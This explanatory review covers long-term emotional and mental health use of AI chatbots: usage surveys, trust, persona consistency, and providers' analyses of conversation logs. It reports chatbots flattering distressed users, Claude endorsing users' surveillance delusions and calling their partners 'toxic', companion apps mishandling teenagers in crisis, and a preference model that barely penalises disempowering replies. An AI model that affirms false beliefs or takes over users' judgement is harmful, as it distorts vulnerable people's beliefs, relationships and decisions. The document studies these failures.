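# Long-term use of AI chatbots for mental health support: trust, stability of character, and harm

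## What long-term emotional use of a chatbot involves

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Long-term emotional use means going back to one, over weeks or months, to talk about distress, loneliness, relationships or other personal problems. Some people use software built for mental health, while others use a general-purpose assistant that they first tried for tasks such as drafting an email.

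Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied how people form the habit of using a chatbot for emotional support. Over six months they interviewed 18 adults in the United States who already used one for support at least once a week, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, school or planning tasks and had moved on to private matters without noticing. "I actually don't remember how I got started," one said. Some could not afford a therapist or had lost their insurance. Others had friends but did not want to complain to them all the time. The chats recorded in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, sometimes staying open in the background while the person cooked or worked. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, but it does show how people can come to confide in a chatbot they first used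 for practical tasks.

### Three kinds of product

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle a wide range of tasks but were not designed as mental health care. Therapy chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, offer structured psychological help, usually exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. Companion apps, such as Replika, offer a lasting artificial friend or partner. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) draw these distinctions in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians asking patients about chatbots, and warn against assuming that evidence about one category holds for another.

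One reason for the warning is that the products behave differently. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, put three scenarios to 25 popular chatbots: a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had suffered a sexual assault, and one using drugs. Two paediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged the replies appropriate in 25 of 30 conversations with general assistants and in 10 of 45 with companion chatbots. General assistants pointed the teenager to a specific source of help in 22 of their conversations, and companion chatbots did so in five. The scenarios were invented, and the figures are dated because the products have changed since early 2025, but pooling the two groups would have hidden the main result.

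Testing conditions also differ. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, point out that clinicians reviewed the messages generated in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Clinicians do not review ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that therapy chatbots have been tested in more randomised trials, while research on companion chatbots relies largely on interviews and observation. Vecchione and colleagues add that company employees with a financial stake ran several of the early therapy chatbot studies.

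However, people do not always use a product as its category suggests. One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues built a romantic partner inside ChatGPT. On Character.ai, a site where users create characters for others to talk to, a character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" has reportedly had nearly 20 million chats. The three category names describe what a company built and tested, so a study also needs to report what each person does with the product.

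### From ELIZA to language models

The first chatbot had a therapist's manner. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. Such a rule turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it does not depend on what "unhappy" means. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can plausibly appear to know nothing. If a psychiatrist responds to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* recounts that users grew attached to the program and remained so after Weizenbaum explained how it worked, and that his secretary,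 who had watched him build it, insisted that he leave the room while she used it.

Woebot, which appeared in 2017, still followed a script, though a far more careful one. According to its maker, Woebot Health, staff writers composed every line and clinicians reviewed it. The program selected lines using something like a complex decision tree. The company retired the app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported. By then many developers had moved to language models, which compose new sentences for each user. Golden and Aboujaoude attribute Woebot's closure partly to that shift and partly to uncertainty over regulation. Language models are more flexible, but clinicians can't review every sentence in advance as they can with a script.

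### How a chatbot produces a reply, and what it keeps

A language model calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It adds one token, then repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text. Further training shapes the tone and values of the replies, and can also make them sycophantic, which means they tend to affirm the user's views, feelings or plans when that is not warranted.

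The model retains nothing of a conversation between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains that by default an application sends the full conversation again with every request. A programmer can write the earlier replies in that transcript instead of using Claude's own, and the model will continue from them. The application can also include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company or developer about how the chatbot should behave. The conversation feels to the user like talking to one continuous listener, but the model computes each reply afresh from a transcript that keeps getting longer.

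Each new conversation with a chatbot starts with an empty transcript. Anything the chatbot seems to remember from earlier conversations comes from storage outside the model, and software selects which items to supply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources, including past chats, "saved memories" (details the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that it stored as useful) and custom instructions, where users say what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should respond. ChatGPT does not remember every detail of every conversation, and what it draws from old chats can change over time. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, which matters to users who confided something while distressed and later want it deleted.

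The provider controls the rest, and OpenAI changed it in several ways in 2026. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational on 22 January, and withdrew GPT-4o and other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. In May it replaced the default model for all users, though paying customers could keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* reported that the behaviour of the replacement, GPT-5.5 Instant, then changed twice under the same name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* introduced a new version of that model for everyday chat but left the version in the company's work and coding tools unchanged, so two versions shared the same name.

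Vecchione and colleagues argue that users have no meaningful say in such updates and no record of what changed. The second claim is too strong for ChatGPT, since OpenAI publishes release notes. It also lets users adjust settings such as warmth. But users can't tell from a note promising a "more conversational" style how the new version will respond when they talk about a parent who has died.

### Three levels of consistency

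A chatbot's persona is the character it presents through its tone, values, manner and limits. It can stay the same or change at three levels, each with different causes and different remedies for the user.

| Level | What the user notices | Usual cause | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | Tone or limits slide as the chat grows longer (persona drift) | Each reply builds on a longer transcript | Start a new conversation |
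| Between sessions | The chatbot lacks something important, or brings up something out of date | The memory software selects different material, or a setting has changed | Correct or delete memories, write custom instructions |
| Across model versions | A familiar name and chat history, with a different manner | The provider alters the model or system prompt (model update) or withdraws the model (model retirement) | Adjust the tone settings; sometimes keep the old model for a while |

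Researchers need to distinguish these levels because a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Even if a model keeps a consistent persona through a four-hour conversation, the company may remove it from the product the next month. Users may also blame an update for a change caused by the memory settings, and researchers cannot identify the cause if they only ask whether the chatbot "changed".

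Consistency is also not good in itself, because a chatbot can be consistent by flattering its user every day for a year. An update that stops the flattery may be an improvement and still feel like a betrayal to the user.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the working alliance

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a chatbot, and trustworthiness is whether the chatbot deserves that reliance. People can trust a chatbot that is not trustworthy at all, as happened with ELIZA. Weizenbaum observed that people in conversation assume the other party has knowledge, insight and the ability to reason. ELIZA had none of these, yet some people were hard to convince that it was not human.

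Participants told Vecchione and colleagues that they disclosed diagnoses, trauma and money troubles to chatbots because nobody was there to judge them. In the United States, these conversations don't have the legal confidentiality of conversations with a licensed clinician, and a court can order a company to hand them over. People confided because of how the conversation felt, but they couldn't tell from that feeling who could later read it.

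Regular use does not prove trust either. Several participants doubted the advice, disliked the flattery and worried about their data, but kept using chatbots because nothing else was available at that hour or price. Whether a chatbot is trustworthy also depends on what it is used for. The experts on a January 2026 panel, summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, were content for people to use ChatGPT or Gemini to find mental health resources. They advised caution over emotional support and advised against relying on any chatbot in a crisis.

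Psychotherapy researchers use a more specific concept than trust, the working alliance. It consists of the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to achieve them. Clients usually rate it in a questionnaire. Across many kinds of therapy, it is among the most robust predictors of whether people stay in treatment and improve. The alliance may not cause these outcomes, since people who are already getting better may think more warmly of their therapist.

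On the same questionnaires, Wysa users and participants in the Therabot trial gave chatbots ratings comparable to those in earlier studies of human therapy. It is less clear what a high score means. Hudon and colleagues describe an experiment by a researcher named Barger in which participants reported an alliance with what they believed was an AI coach, although professional human coaches wrote the replies. This shows that people can feel an alliance with something they believe to be a machine, but not whether a machine's own replies can produce one. Most of the alliance evidence also concerns therapy chatbots, so it may not apply to ChatGPT.

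The questionnaire measures the client's side of the relationship. A human therapist also has professional duties, including disagreeing with the client when it helps. Vecchione and colleagues explain that some habits of thought keep distress going, and that a therapist who affirms them makes them stronger. For example, a man who is afraid that he is seriously ill may ask for reassurance every evening. A kind answer calms him for an hour but also teaches him to deal with the fear by asking again. A therapist might decline to answer and help him tolerate the doubt until it fades. Similarly, when someone describes a quarrel with a partner, the therapist hears only one side and may ask what the partner would say. The alliance makes this bearable because a client who has agreed on the goal can see the purpose of the discomfort.

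C. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the National Academy of Medicine panel that chatbots validate people unconditionally, which "feels very good" but "is not therapy". "Unconditionally" is too strong, because models differ and users can ask for criticism. Some of the 18 participants wrote standing instructions against flattery, but said they constantly had to work to make the chatbot follow them. That is a lot to ask of someone in distress, who may especially want agreement at times when it is unhelpful.

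### What the evidence has to settle

Whether a chatbot helps depends on what it is compared with. One participant wished she had a person to talk to but had only a bot, so her alternative was talking to no one. For someone who quits weekly therapy to use a chatbot, the alternative is a therapist. Studies that report a benefit therefore need to specify the alternative and show that the benefit lasts after the novelty wears off.

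Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot to regulate feelings, with distress or loss of control when it is unavailable. Long hours of use alone do not establish dependence. The man with the ChatGPT partner, who regularly talked to it for hours, also noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back. People who are already lonely may seek out chatbots, so studies have to separate the effects of use from the traits that lead people to use chatbots heavily.

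Distorted judgement is harder to detect, because a person who has become too sure of a one-sided story has no reason to report a problem. Researchers need an outside check, such as reading the conversation or measuring the person's confidence before and after it.

Long-term users can also experience loss. After OpenAI changed the model behind his companion, the same man said the company had "lobotomized" her, and a copy he made on another platform was not the one he knew. This is called identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the chatbot is no longer the one they knew. We cannot tell from one account how many users feel it, or for how long.

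Failures in a crisis need to be measured separately from average benefit, because a chatbot can help most of its users a little and still fail a few of them in an emergency. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a test of five general-purpose models in which harmful replies to people in crisis were rare but clustered in certain models and certain kinds of emergency. A trial with a couple of hundred participants would probably miss such failures.

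## Surveys of who uses chatbots for support and how far they trust them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional or mental health support range from one adult in ten to more than six in ten. Much of that variation comes from whom the researchers surveyed and what they counted as support, so a percentage is hard to interpret without those details.

### Young Americans

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 twice. In one survey, in February and March 2025, it asked 1,058 of them whether they had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", wording it chose so that the youngest would understand. *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13.1% had. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, although the sample had only 147 people of that age.

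McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked 1,009 people a similar question in November 2025, and 19.2% said yes. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) presented this as a rise of more than 40% in a year, but the surveys were closer to nine months apart. The second survey also drew on a different panel and added "stressed" to the list of feelings. The added word could account for some of the increase, because a teenager who has never asked a chatbot about sadness may well have asked about exam stress.

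Regular use seems not to have grown. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought such advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. Multiplying each figure by the share of young people who were users gives 8.6% of the whole age group in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. The increase was therefore among people who had tried a chatbot once or used one occasionally, though both monthly shares are based on fewer than 200 users and could be several points off. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) adds that 10.8% of users in the second survey went back weekly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. Together, these two groups make up about 3% of all Americans aged 12 to 21.

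Young people who are in contact with care also use chatbots. After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, McBain and colleagues found that the odds of use were nearly twice as high among those who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months as among those who had not. The odds were also about twice as high for females as for males.

### Adults

The lowest recent figure for American adults comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), in which 10% said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), based on the same survey, reports that emotional use fell with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over.

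KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% of American adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30. It was 30% among people without health insurance and 14% among those with it. Much of this use was closer to looking things up than to confiding, as only 9% of adults said they had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. That is close to Pew's figure for emotional support.

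Other surveys have produced much higher numbers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that 33% of British participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put weekly use at 8% and daily use at 4%. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) found weekly use among 35% of younger and middle-aged Americans. The highest figure, 63%, comes from a survey by the insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos, which Iraola Iribarren reported for Euronews in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*.

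| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| AISI | 2,028 UK participants, matched to the census | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
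| Ueda, October 2025 | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49 | Using AI on at least one day in a typical week "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns" | 35% |
| AXA and Ipsos, from Iraola Iribarren, January–February 2026 | 19,000 adults aged 18–75 in 18 countries | Using AI tools for questions related to mental health | 63% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Ueda's main figure is more than twice KFF's, although both surveyed the same country, about four months apart, and calculated the figure as a share of all respondents. KFF asked about the past year and Ueda about a typical week, so KFF's figure should have been larger, because anyone who uses a chatbot in a typical week has also used one in the past year.

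Age explains part of the gap. Ueda surveyed nobody over 49, and in KFF's poll the figure was 28% for adults under 30 and 18% for those aged 30 to 49, or roughly 22% combined. Some of the remaining gap of about 13 points probably comes from wording. KFF asked about "information or advice", while Ueda asked about discussing or dealing with concerns, and told respondents that these could range from personal difficulties to mental health conditions. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to answer an angry message from a sister might say yes to Ueda and no to KFF.

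Recruitment probably matters at least as much as wording. KFF's sample came from randomly selected addresses and telephone numbers. Ueda's respondents had signed up to a commercial online panel, then accepted an invitation to a survey about seeking help for mental health. Seventy per cent had seen a mental health professional at some point, and 34% screened positive for moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Ueda warns against reading the results as national estimates. Measuring how much wording and recruitment each contribute to the gap would require a survey that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

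Two British surveys illustrate the effect of recruitment. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of its British respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 33% in AISI's survey. It also used a commercial online panel, but of the 184 British users in its final sample, 45 said they had a PhD and 117 were aged 25 to 34, so the group looks very little like the British public. Among its French respondents, the figure was 20% on the same question.

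A survey figure can double when it is given as a share of chatbot users instead of all adults. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reported Pew's finding that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, so Pew's 10% of all adults is about 20% of chatbot users. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. If half of adults use such tools, that would be about one adult in six, the same as KFF's result.

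The range of estimates widens further when surveys include companionship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one survey in which 13% of American teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship. A teenager who chats with a fictional character for fun may be counted only in the second group. AXA and Ipsos also used broad wording, since a "question related to mental health" could be a factual one about an antidepressant's side effects.

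For the United States, the surveys that recruited participants at random are more reliable. They suggest that 10% to 16% of adults, and 20% to 28% of those under 30, use chatbots for support. Weekly use is less common, at 8% of British adults in AISI's survey and about 3% of young Americans in RAND's. The share of conversations that involve support is much smaller than these shares of people, because even someone who confides in a chatbot mostly asks it about other things.

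### Why people use chatbots, and whom they tell

In most surveys, the most common reasons people give for using chatbots for support are speed and availability. KFF found that 65% of Americans who had used AI for physical or mental health said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Cost was a major reason for 19%. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

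Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 349 Belgian users between October 2025 and March 2026, asking only about mental health. The sample included 73 psychology students and 276 members of the public who answered open calls. Of the public group, 70% valued constant availability, 52% felt well supported and 38% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person. Most wanted to discuss personal concerns or situations in their social lives, and only 14% used a chatbot for company or to feel less lonely. Most (87%) chose ChatGPT, while 2.5% used Replika and nobody named Woebot or Wysa, possibly because neither is available in Dutch. The survey included only users, so it cannot show how common use is. Their choice of product still matters because much of the clinical research concerns chatbots that none of them mentioned.

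Many users keep these conversations to themselves. In RAND's second survey, 63% of young users had told nobody, 28% had told a friend and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. In the Belgian public group, 64% of those in treatment had not told their therapist. The figure was 88% among those whose treatment had ended, but many of them may have started using a chatbot only after their last appointment.

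A therapist who doesn't know that a client uses a chatbot cannot correct its bad advice or notice that the client is getting reassurance from it. Some users have no clinician to tell. KFF found that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. The rest did not necessarily miss care they needed, because the poll counted any request for information, however minor.

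### Trust among users and non-users

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people with loneliness and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, 36% said hurt and 17% said help, and for stress, 29% said hurt and 22% said help. About three in ten were unsure each time. Asian adults, surveyed in English only, were the only ethnic group in which more people said chatbots help with loneliness than said they hurt, by 37% to 25%.

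Adults under 30 use chatbots for support the most, but 49% of them told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt lonely people, while 23% said they do more to help. Nearly all of those who see more harm could be people who don't use chatbots for emotional support, since only about one in five adults under 30 do. Pew's question was also about users in general, and a person may think a chatbot is fine for them but risky for someone lonelier.

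In KFF's poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of people who had not. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, or using them may build trust. A single poll cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only studies that follow the same people can show whether trust changes over months.

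Most people still prefer human help. Ueda asked respondents to rate help from AI and from professionals on pairs of adjectives such as "useless" and "useful". Professionals scored 1.7 points higher on a seven-point scale for a general mental health concern, a very large difference (d = 1.2). Only heavy users rated the two about equally, and just 56 of them answered the version of the question about a general concern. Some of these heavy users spent as little as half an hour with a chatbot on five days a week. In the AXA and Ipsos survey, 38% said they trusted AI more than mental health professionals, but this figure should be treated with the same caution as the survey's 63%.

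### What trust rests on, and use without it

Amat-Lefort and colleagues examined trust among 1,343 people in seven countries who already used chatbots for support. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements, and the researchers estimated how well answers on one subject predicted answers on another. A feeling of privacy predicted trust most strongly. With other answers held constant, a person one standard deviation higher on privacy scored about half a standard deviation higher on trust. Personalised replies predicted trust about half as strongly, and a humanlike manner less strongly still.

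The link between privacy and trust may be partly circular. The questionnaire in *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a companion study, includes the statement "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", which is about both. Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlapped closely in their own data. If the link is real, it is worrying, because a chat can feel private without being legally confidential.

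The factors that affected trust also varied by gender and country. Privacy mattered more to women than to men. A humanlike manner mattered more in Britain and the United States than in continental Europe, and perceived bias reduced trust only in Italy and Spain.

Among users under 45, and among those with a degree, people who trusted the chatbot more also used it more. Among users aged 45 and over and those without a degree, belief in practical benefits, such as being able to talk at any hour, predicted use, but trust did not. The researchers found a similar but statistically weaker pattern among people who placed themselves low on the social ladder. They conclude that these groups bypass trust altogether. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the analysis left out people who had never used a chatbot for support, including any who stayed away out of distrust. The results do suggest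 that low trust does little to limit use among older and less educated people who have already started.

Use of chatbots for support can grow without an increase in trust. Among student users surveyed in Belgium, 53% said their conversations were helpful, but only 18% would recommend the practice to others. KFF found that 65% of people who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool worried about that information's privacy.

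KFF (2026) reported in June that the share of American adults using AI for health information at least monthly had risen from 17% to 29% in two years. Pew Research Center (2026) found chatbot use rising in every age group, although more than 60% of each group said AI was advancing too quickly. People who hold that view may still trust a particular chatbot, and neither national survey series tracked trust in chatbots for emotional support.

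### Why "helpful" does not mean healthier

Most users say chatbots' advice is helpful. About 92% of young users called it somewhat or very helpful in both RAND surveys, though in the second only 25% chose "very helpful" and 67% chose "somewhat". In KFF's poll, 85% of the adults were at least somewhat satisfied with what AI told them about mental health. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful.

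McBain and colleagues caution that such ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice. The ratings can also mislead because people tend to ask for help when they feel worst, and they often feel better by the next morning even without help. They may credit the chatbot for the improvement, and a survey cannot show how they would have felt without it.

The same problem affects any comparison of users with non-users. Ueda found that people with moderate to severe symptoms had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for support, and people with suicidal thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. In the study reported by Gawel, almost half of generative AI users with severe distress used it for support. We cannot tell from these figures whether chatbots make people worse or people in distress seek them out.

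It is also hard to tell whether chatbots replace therapy. Ueda asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they went more or less often since they began using AI, and 28% said less. But two-thirds of them were no longer in treatment, and some may have turned to a chatbot because their therapy had ended. Among the 172 still in treatment, 26% said they went more often and 16% said less.

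## What providers' conversation records show

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Chatbot companies have more direct evidence in the conversations themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published several analyses of them since 2025. These analyses cover millions of conversations. That is more than researchers could read, and reading them would also invade users' privacy, so the companies use language models to do most of the reading.

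### How a model classifies conversations that nobody reads

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations without exposing them to its staff. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, using written descriptions of each level, and summarised what the user and the chatbot had done. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, using typical phrases in place of real quotations. The researchers worked from the counts and these group descriptions.

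Company staff do read some conversations for other purposes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a very small group at OpenAI reads disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with them.

Automatic ratings contain errors, and the published checks only partly show how many. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it and still greatly overstate the number of severe cases. The first model also wrongly discarded just over one in ten of the conversations that mattered.

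Rare events are especially hard to count. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and that a classifier detects 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag 999 people who are not in crisis, so more than half of its alarms would be false, and the estimated rate would be 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates, but OpenAI's announcement does not give them.

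### How much of the conversation is personal

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that only 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 were emotional, meaning that they involved coaching, counselling, relationship advice, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. To check the classifier, three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that Claude agreed with them on the type of conversation in 84% of cases. That much disagreement leaves the exact figure uncertain for a category as small as 2.9%.

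The researchers also compared users' first three messages with their last three and found that the tone became slightly more positive. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, though it did not claim any lasting benefit. Even the short-term result is hard to interpret, because people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. The model rating the messages was also instructed to judge tone and ignore the subject, so it would count "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive, even though that sentence would worry a clinician.

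Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. That could mean users rarely said anything worth challenging, or that Claude challenged them too little. A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), tested this more directly by using a model judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written rules. The judge looked for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The judge was itself a Claude model, so it may have missed kinds of flattery that it would produce itself.

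These requests for guidance made up about 6% of the 2026 sample, about double the 2.9% from a year earlier. The increase does not show that emotional use doubled, because the newer definition included questions about health, careers and money, and the researchers counted each user only once.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

Sharma and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment, a broader danger than sycophancy. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it had happened.

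A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could give the user a false picture of the world. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

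A chatbot can distort users' value judgements when they ask it to make moral judgements for them. For example, people described quarrels with their partners and asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they wanted from the relationship.

Action distortion potential arises when users let the chatbot make or carry out personal decisions. Some users asked what to write to someone they were dating, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. They seem to have sent these messages with little or no change and then come back for the next message.

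About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for reality distortion. Severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also rated users' vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority, because these conditions might make disempowerment more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these conditions were more severe. However, the same model rated everything from the same transcript, so a conversation that looked alarming in one respect may have received higher ratings in the others.

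Personal topics had much higher rates. Counting both moderate and severe cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least one of the three kinds of potential, compared with about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly uses Claude to talk about their life.

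Users who were strongly attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some kept files of names, anniversaries and shared history so they could restore the same partner in each new conversation. The researchers estimated that about a quarter of the conversations showing marked dependence came from people whose human support had collapsed.

A few conversations contained signs that users had actually been disempowered. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The model flagged 0.048% of conversations for signs of distorted beliefs and 0.018% for signs of distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because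 people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the true rates could also be lower, because false alarms inflate counts of rare events.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study change over time, Sharma and colleagues instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

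Two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, came out around the time the rate rose. However, the rate climbed over several months, whereas a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. Conversations on high-risk topics also became more common, but the rate rose within those topics too, so the shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. Users may have become more comfortable disclosing problems. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users click thumbs down over a failed task, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample even if nothing else changes. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the rise is weak evidence that Claude itself became more harmful.

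### Users approved of the flagged conversations

In the same sample, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This held for all three kinds and across topics. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, which suggests that they had not noticed the error. It was well below average when users' judgements or actions showed signs of distortion, but the model often identified those cases by the users' regret.

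People rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated a franker reply. Still, above-average approval is a warning sign, because companies use human preferences to train chatbots. Anthropic does this partly with a preference model, which scores replies during training by predicting how much people would like them.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a preference model rewards disempowering replies. They had Claude write 360 conversations likely to draw a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement, and generated 32 possible replies to each. The preference model then selected its highest-rated reply from sets of increasing size. If it rated disempowering replies higher than others, it would select them more often as the sets grew, because it would have more of them to choose from, and if it rated them lower, it would select them less often. The share of disempowering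 replies among those selected barely changed.

Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it did little to discourage disempowering ones. But it did not favour them as strongly as the thumbs-up ratings might suggest. The test conversations were artificial, and the model that labelled the replies sometimes classed identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

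### Weekly users in distress

In an October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages into numbers of people, which imply about 800 million weekly users. The third number below is calculated from the same total.

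| What users' messages indicated | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

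The same person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. Many of the same people may also appear week after week, so multiplying a weekly figure by 52 does not give a yearly one. OpenAI describes the numbers as initial estimates that could change significantly with better methods.

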